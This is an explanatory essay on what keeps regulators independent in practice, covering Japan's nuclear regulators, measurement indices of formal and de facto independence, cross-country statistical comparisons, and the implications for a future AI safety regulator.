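# What keeps an AI safety regulator independent in practice

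## What it means for a regulator to be independent

An independent regulator is a public body that makes or enforces rules for an industry without taking orders from ministers on individual decisions. Competition authorities, financial supervisors, telecoms regulators and nuclear safety agencies often have this status, and European governments have created many such bodies since the 1980s. A law grants the status, but legal independence is an imperfect guide to whether a regulator makes its own decisions in practice.

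Japan's last two nuclear regulators show the difference. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) oversaw reactors from 2001 to 2012. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, though the law required the minister to put safety first if the two aims conflicted. In June 2007 a team of mostly foreign regulators reviewed NISA for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They spent six days on the review and used documents, interviews, an inspection they watched and NISA's self-assessment. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy-supply agency to which the law attached it, and suggested only that legislation could make this clearer. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011)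 described NISA as "supposedly independent" and said the ministry's influence was strong in reality.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) was set up outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power when it replaced NISA in September 2012. In November 2024 it refused to let the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart it, because an active fault might run directly beneath the building. World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* reports that this was the first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards, and ABC News called it a setback for a country trying to speed up restarts. A decision that goes against the government's interests is about the best outward sign of independence. The NRA also had a stronger legal framework than NISA, so law and practice improved together here, which often doesn't happen.

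### Formal and de facto independence

A regulator's formal independence is the protection from outside control that its founding law and other legal rules give it. Its de facto independence is the degree to which it makes decisions in practice without interference from politicians or the regulated industry. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) divides de facto independence into two parts: the regulator decides for itself what it wants, and it can act on that decision without outsiders stopping it. Both parts are matters of degree, since no agency is free from all outside influence.

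A regulator can lose its independence without receiving an order. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) therefore counts as interference both threats and inducements from politicians and any weight that officials give to politicians' preferences. An official who drops a case because the minister would dislike it has not decided independently, even if the minister never heard of the case.

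Regulators can be more or less independent in practice than the law suggests. Gilardi and Maggetti describe the German financial regulator BaFin and the Swedish competition authority as freer in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal protection that did little for them. Drafting habits explain part of the gap. Hanretty and Koop note that drafters in Commonwealth countries routinely give ministers broad powers meant only for unforeseen events, which makes regulators look less independent than they are. In other countries, politicians are used to ignoring rules that get in their way, so the law overstates regulators' independence. A regulator inside a ministry can also be more independent than one in a separate body, as The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) points out. NISA's position inside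 the ministry was therefore a warning sign, but not proof that it lacked independence.

A regulator that is free from ministers can still come under pressure from the industry it regulates. A steady tilt toward that industry's interests is usually called regulatory capture. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, found that European regulators were considerably insulated from elected politicians, but that the evidence on their relations with business was more mixed. Britain's Financial Services Authority had more than 2,500 staff, wide powers and real distance from the ministry, yet critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Gilardi and Maggetti use the case to show that independence is not enough to prevent failure.

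Some researchers think an agency that depends more on politicians should depend less on industry, and vice versa, because it "cannot be a servant of two masters", in Maggetti's phrase. This argument works only if politicians and industry want different things. A ministry that promotes nuclear power and a utility that sells it want much the same thing from a safety regulator, so depending on either amounts to depending on both.

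Industry can also steer a regulator that has no wish to please it, by controlling what the regulator knows. In September 2026 a committee of outside lawyers reported on Chubu Electric, a Japanese utility that had applied to the NRA to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, in an area where experts expect a very large earthquake. The company had told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and chose the one closest to the average, but its employees had picked the wave they wanted and then selected the other 19 to make it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices, and World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that staff had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data.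 Chubu had applied in 2014 and 2015 but first acknowledged a possible problem in January 2026. The NRA, which refused Tsuruga 2, had therefore spent years assessing Hamaoka partly on rigged data.

### The channels of control

Governments rarely need to give a regulator an instruction. They have at least eight other ways to move it, most of them legal.

A minister can influence a regulator first through appointment, because a like-minded head may do what the minister wants without being asked. Laws limit this power by giving parliament a say in the choice. Dismissal works mainly as a threat, which for-cause protection is meant to weaken by allowing a government to remove an official only for listed reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. Hanretty and Koop traced the careers of 321 heads of 87 European regulators and found few clear-cut dismissals, because most heads left before they could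 be dismissed. The head of Norway's financial regulator, for instance, resigned in 1992 after a dispute with his board and the finance ministry.

A minister can quietly remove a regulator's head by declining to reappoint them, and this is by far the most common method in Hanretty and Koop's material. The minister only has to let the term run out, so a head who wants a second term has a reason to please the minister. When Britain's Labour government declined to reappoint the head of the Office of Fair Trading, some observers said he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries into particular sectors, while others thought he was not up to the job. Nobody had to settle which was true, and that is much of the appeal of this method for ministers. A single non-renewable term prevents ministers from using reappointment in this way.

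A regulator's independence also depends on who controls its money and staff. Many regulators are funded by an appropriation, money that a legislature grants an agency, usually year by year. The legislature can cut this funding without changing the regulator's legal powers. An industry levy, a compulsory fee on regulated companies that pays for their regulator, avoids the yearly vote but gives the companies a reason to complain about the cost. Control of staffing has a similar effect. If a ministry sets headcount and pay, a regulator can end up with no one qualified to use its powers, even if it has all the powers it needs.

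A government can also interfere with a regulator's decisions directly. A law may let a minister overrule the regulator, or the government may insist on vetting rules before they take effect. In the United States, the White House has long reviewed the costs and benefits of rules from ordinary executive agencies, and in early 2025 President Trump extended this review to independent agencies by executive order. Control of publication is easier to overlook. If a ministry must approve a regulator's reports before publication, it can delay or soften the awkward ones, and people outside government can't press for action on findings they haven't read.

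Finally, a government can merge the regulator into another body or abolish it. A merger is less drastic because the functions formally continue, but the regulator loses its own head, budget line and priorities. Regulators are unusually vulnerable to both because constitutions rarely protect them. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022) point out in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings* that a simple parliamentary majority can usually change a European regulator's powers, and sometimes a government decree is enough.

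### Why politicians delegate, and why they may go back on it

Politicians have many ways to keep control of a regulator, so it is odd that they ever give it up. The usual explanation is that a specialised agency knows more than a minister does. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, thinks this explains why politicians delegate a task to specialists but not why they loosen their control over them, since a minister could employ the same specialists and still tell them what to do.

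Gilardi argues mainly that independence makes a government's promises more credible. He borrows an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government wants no houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People suspect it will relent once the houses exist, so they build, and when the voters living there are flooded, it does relent. The government ends up with both the houses and the defences, though it wanted neither and would have had neither if people had believed the announcement. Companies that invest in power grids or telephone networks face the same doubt, because a government may be tempted to raise taxes or cut prices once the networks are built. Handing the decision to a body that does not share the temptation makes the promise easier to believe. But credibility may require independence from companies as well as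 from ministers. Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of newspaper coverage in which the British competition regulator came across as credible and its Swiss counterpart did not, although both were free of political control. The likely reason was that the press doubted the Swiss regulator's independence from industry. The comparison covers only two regulators, so it is weak evidence at most.

A government that expects to lose office may also create an independent regulator to make its policy harder for the next government to change. Britain's Conservatives created regulators that Labour could not easily take over partly for this reason. The arrangement also constrains the party that created it if that party returns to power, so it best suits a party that expects to lose and then stay out of office for a long time. Another motive is to avoid blame. If an independent body raises electricity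 prices or bans a product, the minister can truthfully say that someone else decided.

Several of these motives also give politicians a reason to leave the regulator alone afterwards. A minister who visibly interferes with it is blamed for its decisions again, and investors stop believing the government's promise. Hanretty and Koop add that some politicians think meddling is improper and others fear being criticised for it. But the flood-plain problem remains, because a government that can repeal the regulator's independence next year must still be trusted not to. Researchers disagree about how this problem relates to veto players, the actors whose agreement is needed to change a policy or law. Scholars of central banks tend to see veto players as a precondition for independence, because delegation means little if one party can cancel it alone. Many scholars of regulation see them as a substitute,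 because a government can make believable promises without an independent agency where change is already hard.

Politicians turn against regulators when prices rise, when a controversy breaks, or when a new government has different priorities. Rangoni and Thatcher studied telecoms and electricity regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2000 to 2020 and found many attempts to take powers back. Most of these attempts were dropped, reversed or only temporary, and the regulators gained new powers over the same period. The strongest evidence suggests that governments were restrained by European Union law, enforced by a Commission and a court that national majorities could not overrule. The findings are therefore less reassuring for regulators without similar outside protection.

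### The democratic objection

One objection to regulatory independence is that voters can remove a minister but not the head of an agency, even though regulatory decisions involve values as well as facts. *The Separation of Powers*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an American group that litigates against government power, argues that no one can take politics out of policymaking, and that even undisputed findings do not determine what to do about them. A safety regulator may know the probability of an accident fairly well, but how much of that risk people should accept in exchange for cheaper electricity is a question of values.

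Jamison (2025), in *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, argues that agency independence barely exists in the United States. Obama's White House pushed the communications regulator on net neutrality, Biden's drew the Federal Trade Commission into its programme, and on this view Trump's order mostly wrote down what presidents already did. The history is fair, but informal pressure leaves an official room to refuse, and a formal duty to follow the president's priorities takes much of that room away. Jamison still wants real independence, because it makes rules more predictable.

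The better reply to the democratic objection is that independence need not cover everything. Research on central banks distinguishes the freedom to choose goals from the freedom to choose how to reach them. An elected legislature can set the goals in law and leave individual decisions, such as licences and fines, to the regulator. The legislature can demand reports and change the law if it dislikes the results, and courts can strike down decisions that exceed the regulator's powers. Jamison's own account shows that American agencies already work under most of these constraints. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, also insists that independence "cannot come at the price of accountability". It found that only a quarter of regulators receive a formal statement of how the government expects them to behave, which suggests that governments often neglect this open way of steering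 a regulator.

The reply is weaker when legislatures write vague goals, as they often do, because whoever decides what a vague goal means is making policy. Gilardi and Maggetti cite a comparison of financial and competition regulators in the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland, which found that the agencies played a central part in drafting the laws they would later enforce, more so than expert commissions or organised interests. An independent regulator with a vague mandate is therefore harder to defend than one whose legislature has specified the level of safety it wants.

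### Why AI raises the question

The IAEA standard that NISA's reviewers applied calls for a regulator independent of both the bodies that promote a technology and those that run the facilities. Both conditions are difficult to meet for AI because governments promote it as a source of growth and military strength, buy it for their own offices and armed forces, and also regulate it. A strict safety finding can therefore embarrass the government that bought the system. The American unit that tests AI models, founded as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American companies.

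Gilardi expects governments to grant regulators the most independence where they need to reassure investors, and less where the aim is to protect the public from harm. An AI safety regulator's aim is mostly to protect the public, so the need to reassure investors, the strongest motive for delegation, is weaker. Its independence would reassure the public more than it would reassure investors, some of whom would rather have no regulator at all.

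A handful of AI companies hold most of the expertise. They have the training records, the computing power and the unreleased models, and they employ many of the people who could tell a regulator whether a safety claim is true. Chubu Electric passed off a hand-picked seismic wave as an average one even though earthquake science is an old discipline with plenty of specialists outside the utilities. An AI regulator would have far fewer outside specialists to ask.

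## How researchers measure independence

Researchers measure formal independence by scoring the laws that govern a regulator. De facto independence is harder to measure because nobody keeps a record of a minister's phone calls or the cases an official quietly drops. Researchers infer it from measurable facts, such as how long agency heads stay in their jobs, or they ask people who deal with the regulator. These methods often give different results for the same agency, so the reliability of a finding depends on the measure used.

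### Scoring the law

Most legal indices of independence are modelled on research on central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) coded 16 features of the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. The features cover the governor's appointment and tenure, the bank's say over monetary policy, its legal objectives, and the limits on its lending to the government. They scored each feature from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5 and a term under four years 0.

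Researchers average the codes in two rounds to get a score. Suppose a law gives the governor a five-year term (0.5), lets a single minister choose the governor (0), allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bars the governor from other government posts (1). The mean is 0.58. The governor's position has a weight of 0.20 in the index, so it adds about 0.12 to the bank's total. The other features are added similarly, and the total again runs from 0 to 1. In the 1980s West Germany scored highest, at 0.69, and Poland lowest, at 0.10.

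Cukierman and colleagues picked the weights they found most plausible, though equal weights gave much the same index. Limits on lending to the government carry half of the total weight. That weighting suits a study of inflation but would be useless for a food safety agency.

Gilardi adapted the method to regulators, with 21 questions in five groups: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Officials filled in questionnaires on what their statutes provided, and the score is the average of the five groups. Across 106 cases in Western Europe, the mean was 0.41 and the highest score was 0.83. About a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated the sector itself. Because each group makes up a fifth of the score, a question counts for more when its group has fewer questions. The only question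 about powers counts six times as much as the one about dismissing the head, which is one of six in its group.

A legal index can miss customs that weaken independence. Argentina's central bank law gave the governor a four-year term and scored 0.40 in the 1980s, well above Britain's 0.27. But by custom, governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average from 1950 to 1989.

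Researchers are still rebuilding the legal indices. *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (Romelli, 2022) covers 155 countries from 1972 to 2017, so researchers can follow reforms over time. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024), written for the International Monetary Fund, proposes another index. Wider coverage would still not have revealed the Argentine custom.

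### Letting the data set the weights

Hanretty and Koop argued in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* that the older indices had deeper faults than arbitrary weights. Several count broad powers as independence, although an agency can use narrow powers freely or wide ones on a minister's orders. Some give a lower score when the law is silent. If a statute doesn't mention whether the agency's head may also hold a government post, Gilardi's index scores it as if it allowed this, although the drafters may have thought the ban too obvious to write down. The indices also assume that the possible answers to each question have a known order and are equally spaced. They deduct half a point if the law allows one reappointment and a whole point if it allows several, but a head who has already served two terms may be ready to retire and care little about a third.

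To test these assumptions, Hanretty and Koop approached 502 regulators around the world and received usable answers from 175. The survey never mentioned independence, so that officials would be less tempted to give flattering replies. The researchers then compared the answers with the statutes of 20 European competition authorities. Agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves some error. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to reply, so the results may not hold for poor ones.

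They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method that examiners use to find out which test questions separate strong students from weak ones. It treats formal independence as a latent trait, something that nobody can observe directly but that shows in the answers, as mathematical ability shows in exam results. For each agency and each legal provision the model has the form

y = α + βθ + ε

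where θ is the agency's formal independence, α is a baseline for the provision and ε is random error. The higher y is, the more protective the provision is likely to be. As y passes one threshold after another, the predicted answer moves up a category, from a four-year term to a five-year term and so on. The model estimates these thresholds from the data, so the steps need not be equal.

The discrimination parameter, β, acts as a provision's weight. It is high if agencies with strong legal protection overall usually have the provision and agencies with weak protection usually lack it. It is near zero if the provision is about equally common in strong and weak laws, and negative if the supposedly protective provision is more common in weak laws.

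Hanretty and Koop dropped four items whose β was negative or close to zero: whether the agency alone is competent in its field, what it must report to parliament, how its head is appointed, and how its board is appointed. Older indices treat an agency as more independent if parliament, rather than the government, appoints its leaders. In the survey, however, agencies with government-appointed leaders tended to have more protection elsewhere in the law. The older ranking was already doubtful, since a cabinet with a majority controls parliament's choice, and parties that share out the seats on a board may each fill theirs with a loyalist. Hanretty and Koop think the method of appointment may still affect de facto independence, which their model does not measure.

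The remaining items differ widely in weight, as this selection shows:

| Provision | Weight (β) |
|---|---|
| Whether the head may hold other public offices | 1.52 |
| Whether board members can be reappointed | 1.35 |
| Whether the head has a fixed term | 1.16 |
| Whether the law states that the agency is independent | 1.09 |
| Grounds for dismissing the head | 0.58 |
| Who controls the budget | 0.16 |
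| Where the funding comes from | 0.13 |

The low weights in the last two rows mean that a regulator's funding is a poor guide to what the rest of its law provides. A regulator with strong protection on paper is almost as likely as a weakly protected one to depend on government grants. The weights don't mean that money hardly matters, because a legislature can cripple either kind of regulator by halving its grant.

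The same caution applies to the provisions at the top of the table. The model's weights reflect which provisions lawmakers tend to grant together, and these may not be the ones that stop a minister from interfering. If drafters everywhere copied the same useless clauses, those clauses would get high weights.

### Counting how often heads are replaced

Hanretty and Koop measured de facto independence with two indicators borrowed from research on central banks. The turnover rate (TOR) is one divided by the average tenure, in years, of an agency's heads. Political vulnerability (VUL) is the share of government changes followed within six months by a change of agency head. High values of either suggest low independence. Both require only dates, which Hanretty and Koop took from press releases and newspapers.

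VUL assumes that a head who leaves soon after a change of government probably had some tie to the old one. The new ministers may have forced the head out, or the head may have felt that the ministers should be free to choose a successor. If the head's term expired then, the law may have timed terms to elections so that each government could choose its own head. TOR is cruder, but it also counts heads whom ministers push out or decline to reappoint between changes of government.

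An invented regulator shows how the two combine. It has had five heads in 20 years, so the average tenure is four years and TOR is 1/4, or 0.25. The government changed six times in that period, and twice a new head followed within six months, so VUL is 2/6, or 0.33. The two numbers have different spreads, so Hanretty and Koop express each as a distance from the average of their 87 European regulators, in standard deviations. TOR in that sample has a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and VUL has a mean of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.14:

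- TOR: (0.25 − 0.19) / 0.12 = 0.50
- VUL: (0.33 − 0.09) / 0.14 = 1.74 (with VUL unrounded)

The two distances average 1.12. Subtracting that from one, so that higher scores mean more independence, gives a score of about −0.12. The sample mean is 1 and the lowest real score is −2.03, so the invented regulator is well below average but far from the bottom.

Most of its bad score comes from two appointments. If one of the two new heads had arrived seven months after the change of government instead of five, VUL would have been 0.17 and the score about 0.48. The six-month limit is a convention, and changing it affects results from real data too. With a limit of nine or twelve months, Hanretty and Koop's estimated link between formal and de facto independence becomes statistically weaker. They also count every election as a change of government, even if the same party wins. A re-elected government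 has little reason to remove its own appointee, so VUL can look low where voters seldom change the party in power.

A count of departures also doesn't measure how harsh they were. After the Greek election of March 2004, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator, and prosecutors soon charged its former head with negligence. But the regulator's VUL is still low, at 0.20, because only one of the five government changes in the period led to a new head.

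These measures work best for old agencies. An average tenure means very little when an agency has had only one or two heads, and most of the bodies that test or regulate AI are only a few years old. Even for an old agency, a single average over its whole history can hide a recent loss of independence.

### Telling independence from obedience

A regulator's head who stays for 15 years may have been too well protected to remove, or may have done what every minister wanted. TOR and VUL are low in both cases. Cukierman and colleagues thought that the very low turnover of central bank governors in Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain probably reflected compliance. They expected turnover to signal dependence only above roughly 0.20 to 0.25 changes a year, when governors begin to serve for less time than governments. The average regulator in Hanretty and Koop's sample has a TOR of 0.19, just below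 that range, so TOR may be a poor measure of independence for about half of Europe's regulators.

Hanretty and Koop checked for obedient heads by looking at those who had served at least 12 years, or about three parliamentary terms. They found 26, of whom 18 had led agencies with a VUL of zero. They took this as a sign that these heads were not subservient, but a head who obeyed each new government could also have kept the job that long. The biographies they collected are better evidence. Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental agency, successfully opposed the government's plan to dam a river and later served under two conservative governments. Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat, ran Denmark's environmental regulator for years under a Conservative-led government. Gordon Borrie led Britain's Office of Fair Trading for 16 years, mostly under the Conservatives, and then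 entered the House of Lords for Labour. Paulsson's case is the strongest because he opposed a specific government decision. The other two show that a head had different politics from ministers, which does not prove that he resisted them at work.

Heads also leave for reasons unrelated to politics, such as retirement, illness or a better job, and in some countries people expect a regulator to move on after a few years. Hanretty and Koop compared TOR with the turnover of company chief executives in each country and found almost no correlation (−0.08), so TOR does not merely reflect how often bosses of all kinds change jobs. They also compared their measure with one from Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, which records the share of heads who left before completing two-thirds of their term, and found a correlation of 0.67. This second correlation makes ordinary retirement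 a less likely explanation, but it cannot show that politicians caused the exits, and it is partly automatic because every early exit also shortens the average tenure.

Counting early exits misses heads who serve a full term and are then refused another, although refusing reappointment is the method governments use most to remove them. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, therefore record both whether the old governor left prematurely and whether the new one came from the government's own ranks. Knowing who the successor is helps to distinguish a purge from a retirement, but neither record identifies governors who kept the job by giving way to the government.

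### Asking the people involved

Researchers can detect obedience by asking people who have seen it. Cukierman and colleagues sent a questionnaire to monetary policy specialists at central banks and received enough answers to score 23 countries. The specialists reported, for example, whether the bank ever won a conflict with the government, who set its budget, and how tight the limits on lending were in practice. West Germany again came first, with a score of 1.00. But Costa Rica came second, and some respondents may have been rating the banks they worked for.

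The three measures were barely correlated. Across all countries, the rank correlation between the legal index and governor turnover was zero, and the questionnaire's correlations with the other two were below 0.1. The one modest exception was a correlation of 0.33 between the legal index and the questionnaire in industrial countries, where practice seems to follow the law more closely. Cukierman and colleagues concluded that each measure captures a different aspect of independence and combined them, but at least one of the measures may be mostly noise.

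The OECD has a larger dataset, which covers the formal arrangements of regulators in six network sectors, such as energy and telecoms, in 33 countries. Cavassini, Naru and Below (2016), in the LSE's *Are regulators the new Men in Black?*, report that Germany and Italy ranked as the most independent on paper. In Gilardi's index, by contrast, the typical German regulator scores below 0.3, among the lowest in Western Europe. Both results can be right, because Gilardi's data are older and include food safety and environmental agencies, which usually have less protection than network regulators. A claim that German regulators are independent therefore means little unless the sector and index are specified.

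The OECD dataset leaves out practices that no law requires, so regulators that choose to publish their plans in advance get no credit for it. *Being an Independent Regulator* (OECD, 2016) reports a follow-up survey of 48 regulators in 26 countries about their daily practice. Of those funded by the executive, 88 per cent received their money one year at a time. Only eight of the 48 used a search committee to find a new chair. These answers show where someone could put pressure on a regulator, but not whether anyone did. The OECD also looks for moments when several risks coincide, such as an election, a jump in oil prices and the arrival of a new agency head. This is useful as a warning, but it does not produce a score that researchers can compare across agencies.

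### Influence from industry

Most of these measures cover only independence from politicians. Gilardi's index can even count dependence on industry as independence. For source of funding, it gives the full 1.00 to a regulator funded entirely by fees from the companies it regulates, and 0 to one funded by the government. This scoring makes sense if the only threat to independence is the finance minister. Hanretty and Koop restrict both of their studies to independence from politics. TOR can mislead anyone who forgets this limit, because the turnover rate rises equally whether a head leaves early for a well-paid job at a regulated company or is forced out by the minister.

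Maggetti scored independence from politicians and from companies separately. Gilardi and Maggetti list the signs he used for companies: how often staff move between the agency and the companies, how often the two meet, whether board members have other professional activities, how much outsiders influence the regulation itself, and whether the agency has enough money and a suitable organisation to do its job. Unlike Gilardi's index, this measure considers whether the budget is adequate rather than who pays it. Collecting such detail takes a lot of work, and Maggetti covered only 16 regulators.

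A network study includes companies by asking organisations across a sector who influences whom. Ingold, Varone and Stokman (2013) used this method to study ComCom, the Swiss telecoms regulator, in *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies*. They sent questionnaires to 31 organisations, including ministries, parliamentary committees, phone companies and courts, and 25 replied. Each named the organisations that affected its decisions and those whose decisions it affected. Each also picked the three most important organisations, and an organisation's reputation score was the share of votes it received.

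The calculation gives more weight to pressure from powerful organisations. In the study's toy example, regulator A has a reputation of 0.8, and three organisations with reputations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 influence it. A's share of the combined score of 2.1 is 0.38, and the remaining 0.62 is the constraint that the others place on it. Repeating the calculation for every organisation that A influences gives A's total impact on them, which is 0.75. A's net independence is its impact minus the constraint on it, or 0.13.

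ComCom, the Swiss telecoms regulator, scored 0.54 overall, made up of 0.47 for independence from the phone companies, 0.10 from elected authorities and −0.03 from other regulators and the courts. Other measures ignore this last kind of independence. ComCom supported a merger of two phone companies, and no minister or company overruled it, but the Swiss competition authority blocked the merger.

ComCom's net figure of 0.47 towards companies is high only because ComCom had a large impact on them, as any regulator with legal power over an industry does. Companies constrained ComCom exactly as much as elected authorities did, at 0.28 each. The method thus mixes power with independence, the same fault that Hanretty and Koop found in the legal indices. The constraint figure is a better guide to capture, though it also needs interpretation. The survey recorded four phone companies as influencing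 ComCom's decisions, but a ComCom official explained that the regulator responded to their behaviour in the market and not to their opinions. A regulator should respond to the market, and a questionnaire cannot easily distinguish that from giving in to lobbying.

Surveys also record only the influence that people notice. A survey of Japan's nuclear regulator would have missed Chubu Electric's rigged earthquake data until the fraud was discovered.

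## Comparisons of regulators across countries and sectors

A legislature can rewrite a regulator's legal protection fairly easily, so it matters whether regulators with stronger legal protection are freer in practice. Hanretty and Koop tested this on their 87 regulators, which span 17 Western European countries and seven sectors: competition, financial markets, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment. They compared each regulator's legal protection with its de facto score, which combines TOR and VUL.

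At first sight, regulators' formal independence was almost unrelated to their independence in practice. The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Knowing how well the law protected a regulator hardly helped predict how long its heads stayed in office or whether they survived a change of government.

Hanretty and Koop then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The other factors included the number of veto players in each country and the rule of law, the degree to which courts and officials apply the law even against the government. Their measure of the rule of law was a World Bank score that combines 77 indicators from 31 sources. With both factors held constant, regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice. If legal protection had no effect, chance would produce an estimate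 this large less than once in a hundred times.

### How a zero correlation can hide an effect

Ennser-Jedenastik's *Credibility vs. Control* reports that strong regulatory statutes in Western Europe tend to go with a weaker rule of law. Its set of agencies largely overlaps with Hanretty and Koop's. A regulator with a strong statute is therefore more likely to work in a country where politicians take statutes lightly, and in a raw comparison the two effects cancel out. Veto players have a similar masking effect. Gilardi and Maggetti report that countries with few veto players give their regulators more legal protection, but having few veto players also makes it easier for a government to punish a regulator.

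Hanretty and Koop's simpler model shows how this works in numbers:

de facto independence = −1.852 + 1.047 × formal independence + 1.226 × rule of law + 0.200 × veto players

In the sample, formal independence scores range from 0 to 0.99 and rule of law scores from 0.62 to 1.94. Suppose countries A and B each have three veto players and two regulators, but A's rule of law score is 0.4 higher, about the gap between Britain and Spain.

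| Invented regulator | Rule of law | Formal independence | Predicted de facto independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, weaker law | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| Country A, stronger law | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.58 |
| Country B, weaker law | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Country B, stronger law | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.20 |

Within each country, the regulator with the stronger law scores 0.21 higher. But across all four regulators, the correlation between law and practice is 0.03, the same as in the real data, because country B has stronger statutes and a weaker rule of law. Someone who looked only at the last two columns would wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

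An effect that appears only after adding controls may depend on which controls are chosen. Hanretty and Koop tried several alternatives, including Gilardi's original legal scores, a different measure of the rule of law, and a shorter period from 1990 to 2010, and the main results held. But the rule of law and the number of veto players differ mainly between countries, and with only 17 countries it is hard to separate their effects. When they added population to their three main factors, the model left no differences between countries unexplained, which they took as a sign that it was too complex for the data.

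### How much the law adds

Formal independence has a modest effect on de facto independence. An increase of one standard deviation (0.22) in formal independence raises de facto independence by about 0.2 points, on a measure whose standard deviation is 0.82. The same relative increase in the rule of law adds about 0.5 points. Hanretty and Koop rank formal independence slightly ahead of veto players, but the coefficients in their simpler model put veto players slightly ahead, so neither clearly has the larger effect.

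The two parts of the de facto score show the size of the effect more concretely. On average, 9 per cent of government changes led to a new agency head within six months. A typical increase in legal protection cuts that to about 5 per cent. The effect on ordinary turnover is weaker and less statistically certain, with average tenure rising from a little over five years to a little under six.

Hanretty and Koop also asked what it would take to make the Greek financial markets regulator as independent as Germany's BaFin, which scores almost 2.25 points higher. Moving from the weakest law in the sample to the strongest adds only about one point, and moving from the weakest rule of law to the strongest adds about 1.6. Greece would therefore need both changes. It would have to match Norway's rule of law and give its regulator the third-highest legal protection in the sample. BaFin is freer in practice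 than on paper, so its independence does not come from an exceptional statute. A country with a weak rule of law needs a much stronger law than Germany's to reach the same result.

Hanretty and Koop are still fairly optimistic about legal reform, because a parliament can amend a statute in one session, whereas nobody knows how to strengthen the rule of law through a vote. Their optimism is reasonable as long as reformers expect only a small improvement.

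The result also depends on counting a departure as political only if it falls within a six-month window. With a window of nine or twelve months, the estimated effect of the law is not statistically significant even at the 10% level, the loosest threshold in common use. A longer window probably includes more ordinary departures, which would make a real effect harder to detect. But a government may also take nine months to find a successor it likes, so a robust finding should hold with a longer window too.

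Political salience, the importance that politicians attach to a policy area, had no measurable effect (estimate 0.004, standard error 0.021), and an alternative measure gave a similar result. This is surprising, because one would expect ministers to spend their limited time on the agencies they care about most. However, the salience measure rates each agency's ministry rather than the agency itself, so an obscure agency under an important ministry gets a high score. It also cannot capture a sudden rise in attention after an accident or scandal, which is when an AI safety regulator would be most exposed.

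### Sixteen regulators in closer detail

Maggetti studied only 16 Western European regulators, but in much more depth, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the law. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which looks for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. An agency can belong partly to a fuzzy set, with a membership between 0 and 1. For example, it might have a membership of 0.8 in the set of agencies with strong legal protection and 0.4 in the set of old agencies.

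The researcher then compares memberships case by case. Legal protection would be sufficient for de facto independence if every agency were at least as independent in practice as on paper, and necessary if no agency were more independent in practice than on paper. The method can also combine conditions. An agency's membership in the set "old and legally protected" is the lower of its two memberships, here 0.4, because it can't belong to the combined set more than it belongs to either set alone.

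Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. BaFin and the Swedish competition authority were more independent than their laws provided for, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency were less independent than their strong laws would suggest.

The agencies with the most freedom from politicians tended either to be old or to have both strong legal protection and several veto players around them. A strong law seems to have helped where no single party could easily get round it. Age may help because an agency gradually builds up its own expertise and habits. Hanretty and Koop also tested age and found no significant effect, but they had only one score for each agency and warn that this is a poor way to study ageing. The question remains open, and it matters for AI oversight bodies because almost all of them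 are young.

The regulators most independent of industry took an active part in European networks of regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that colleagues abroad supply expertise and act as allies in disputes at home. Independence could also lead to participation, since a regulator with enough staff and confidence to resist companies can more easily send people to meetings abroad.

### Why the two studies disagree

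The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because Maggetti looked for conditions that hold in every case, while Hanretty and Koop estimated an average effect. Legal protection can make a regulator more likely to be independent in practice, even though some regulators are independent without it and others have it but are not independent.

Sample size also matters. Gilardi and Maggetti fitted a simple regression line to the 16 agencies and found a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so the true slope could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3. That range includes both a harmful effect and a strong beneficial one, and the 16 cases therefore cannot rule out the effect that Hanretty and Koop found. The regression also left out the rule of law, and Hanretty and Koop's own 87 agencies showed no relationship when it was omitted.

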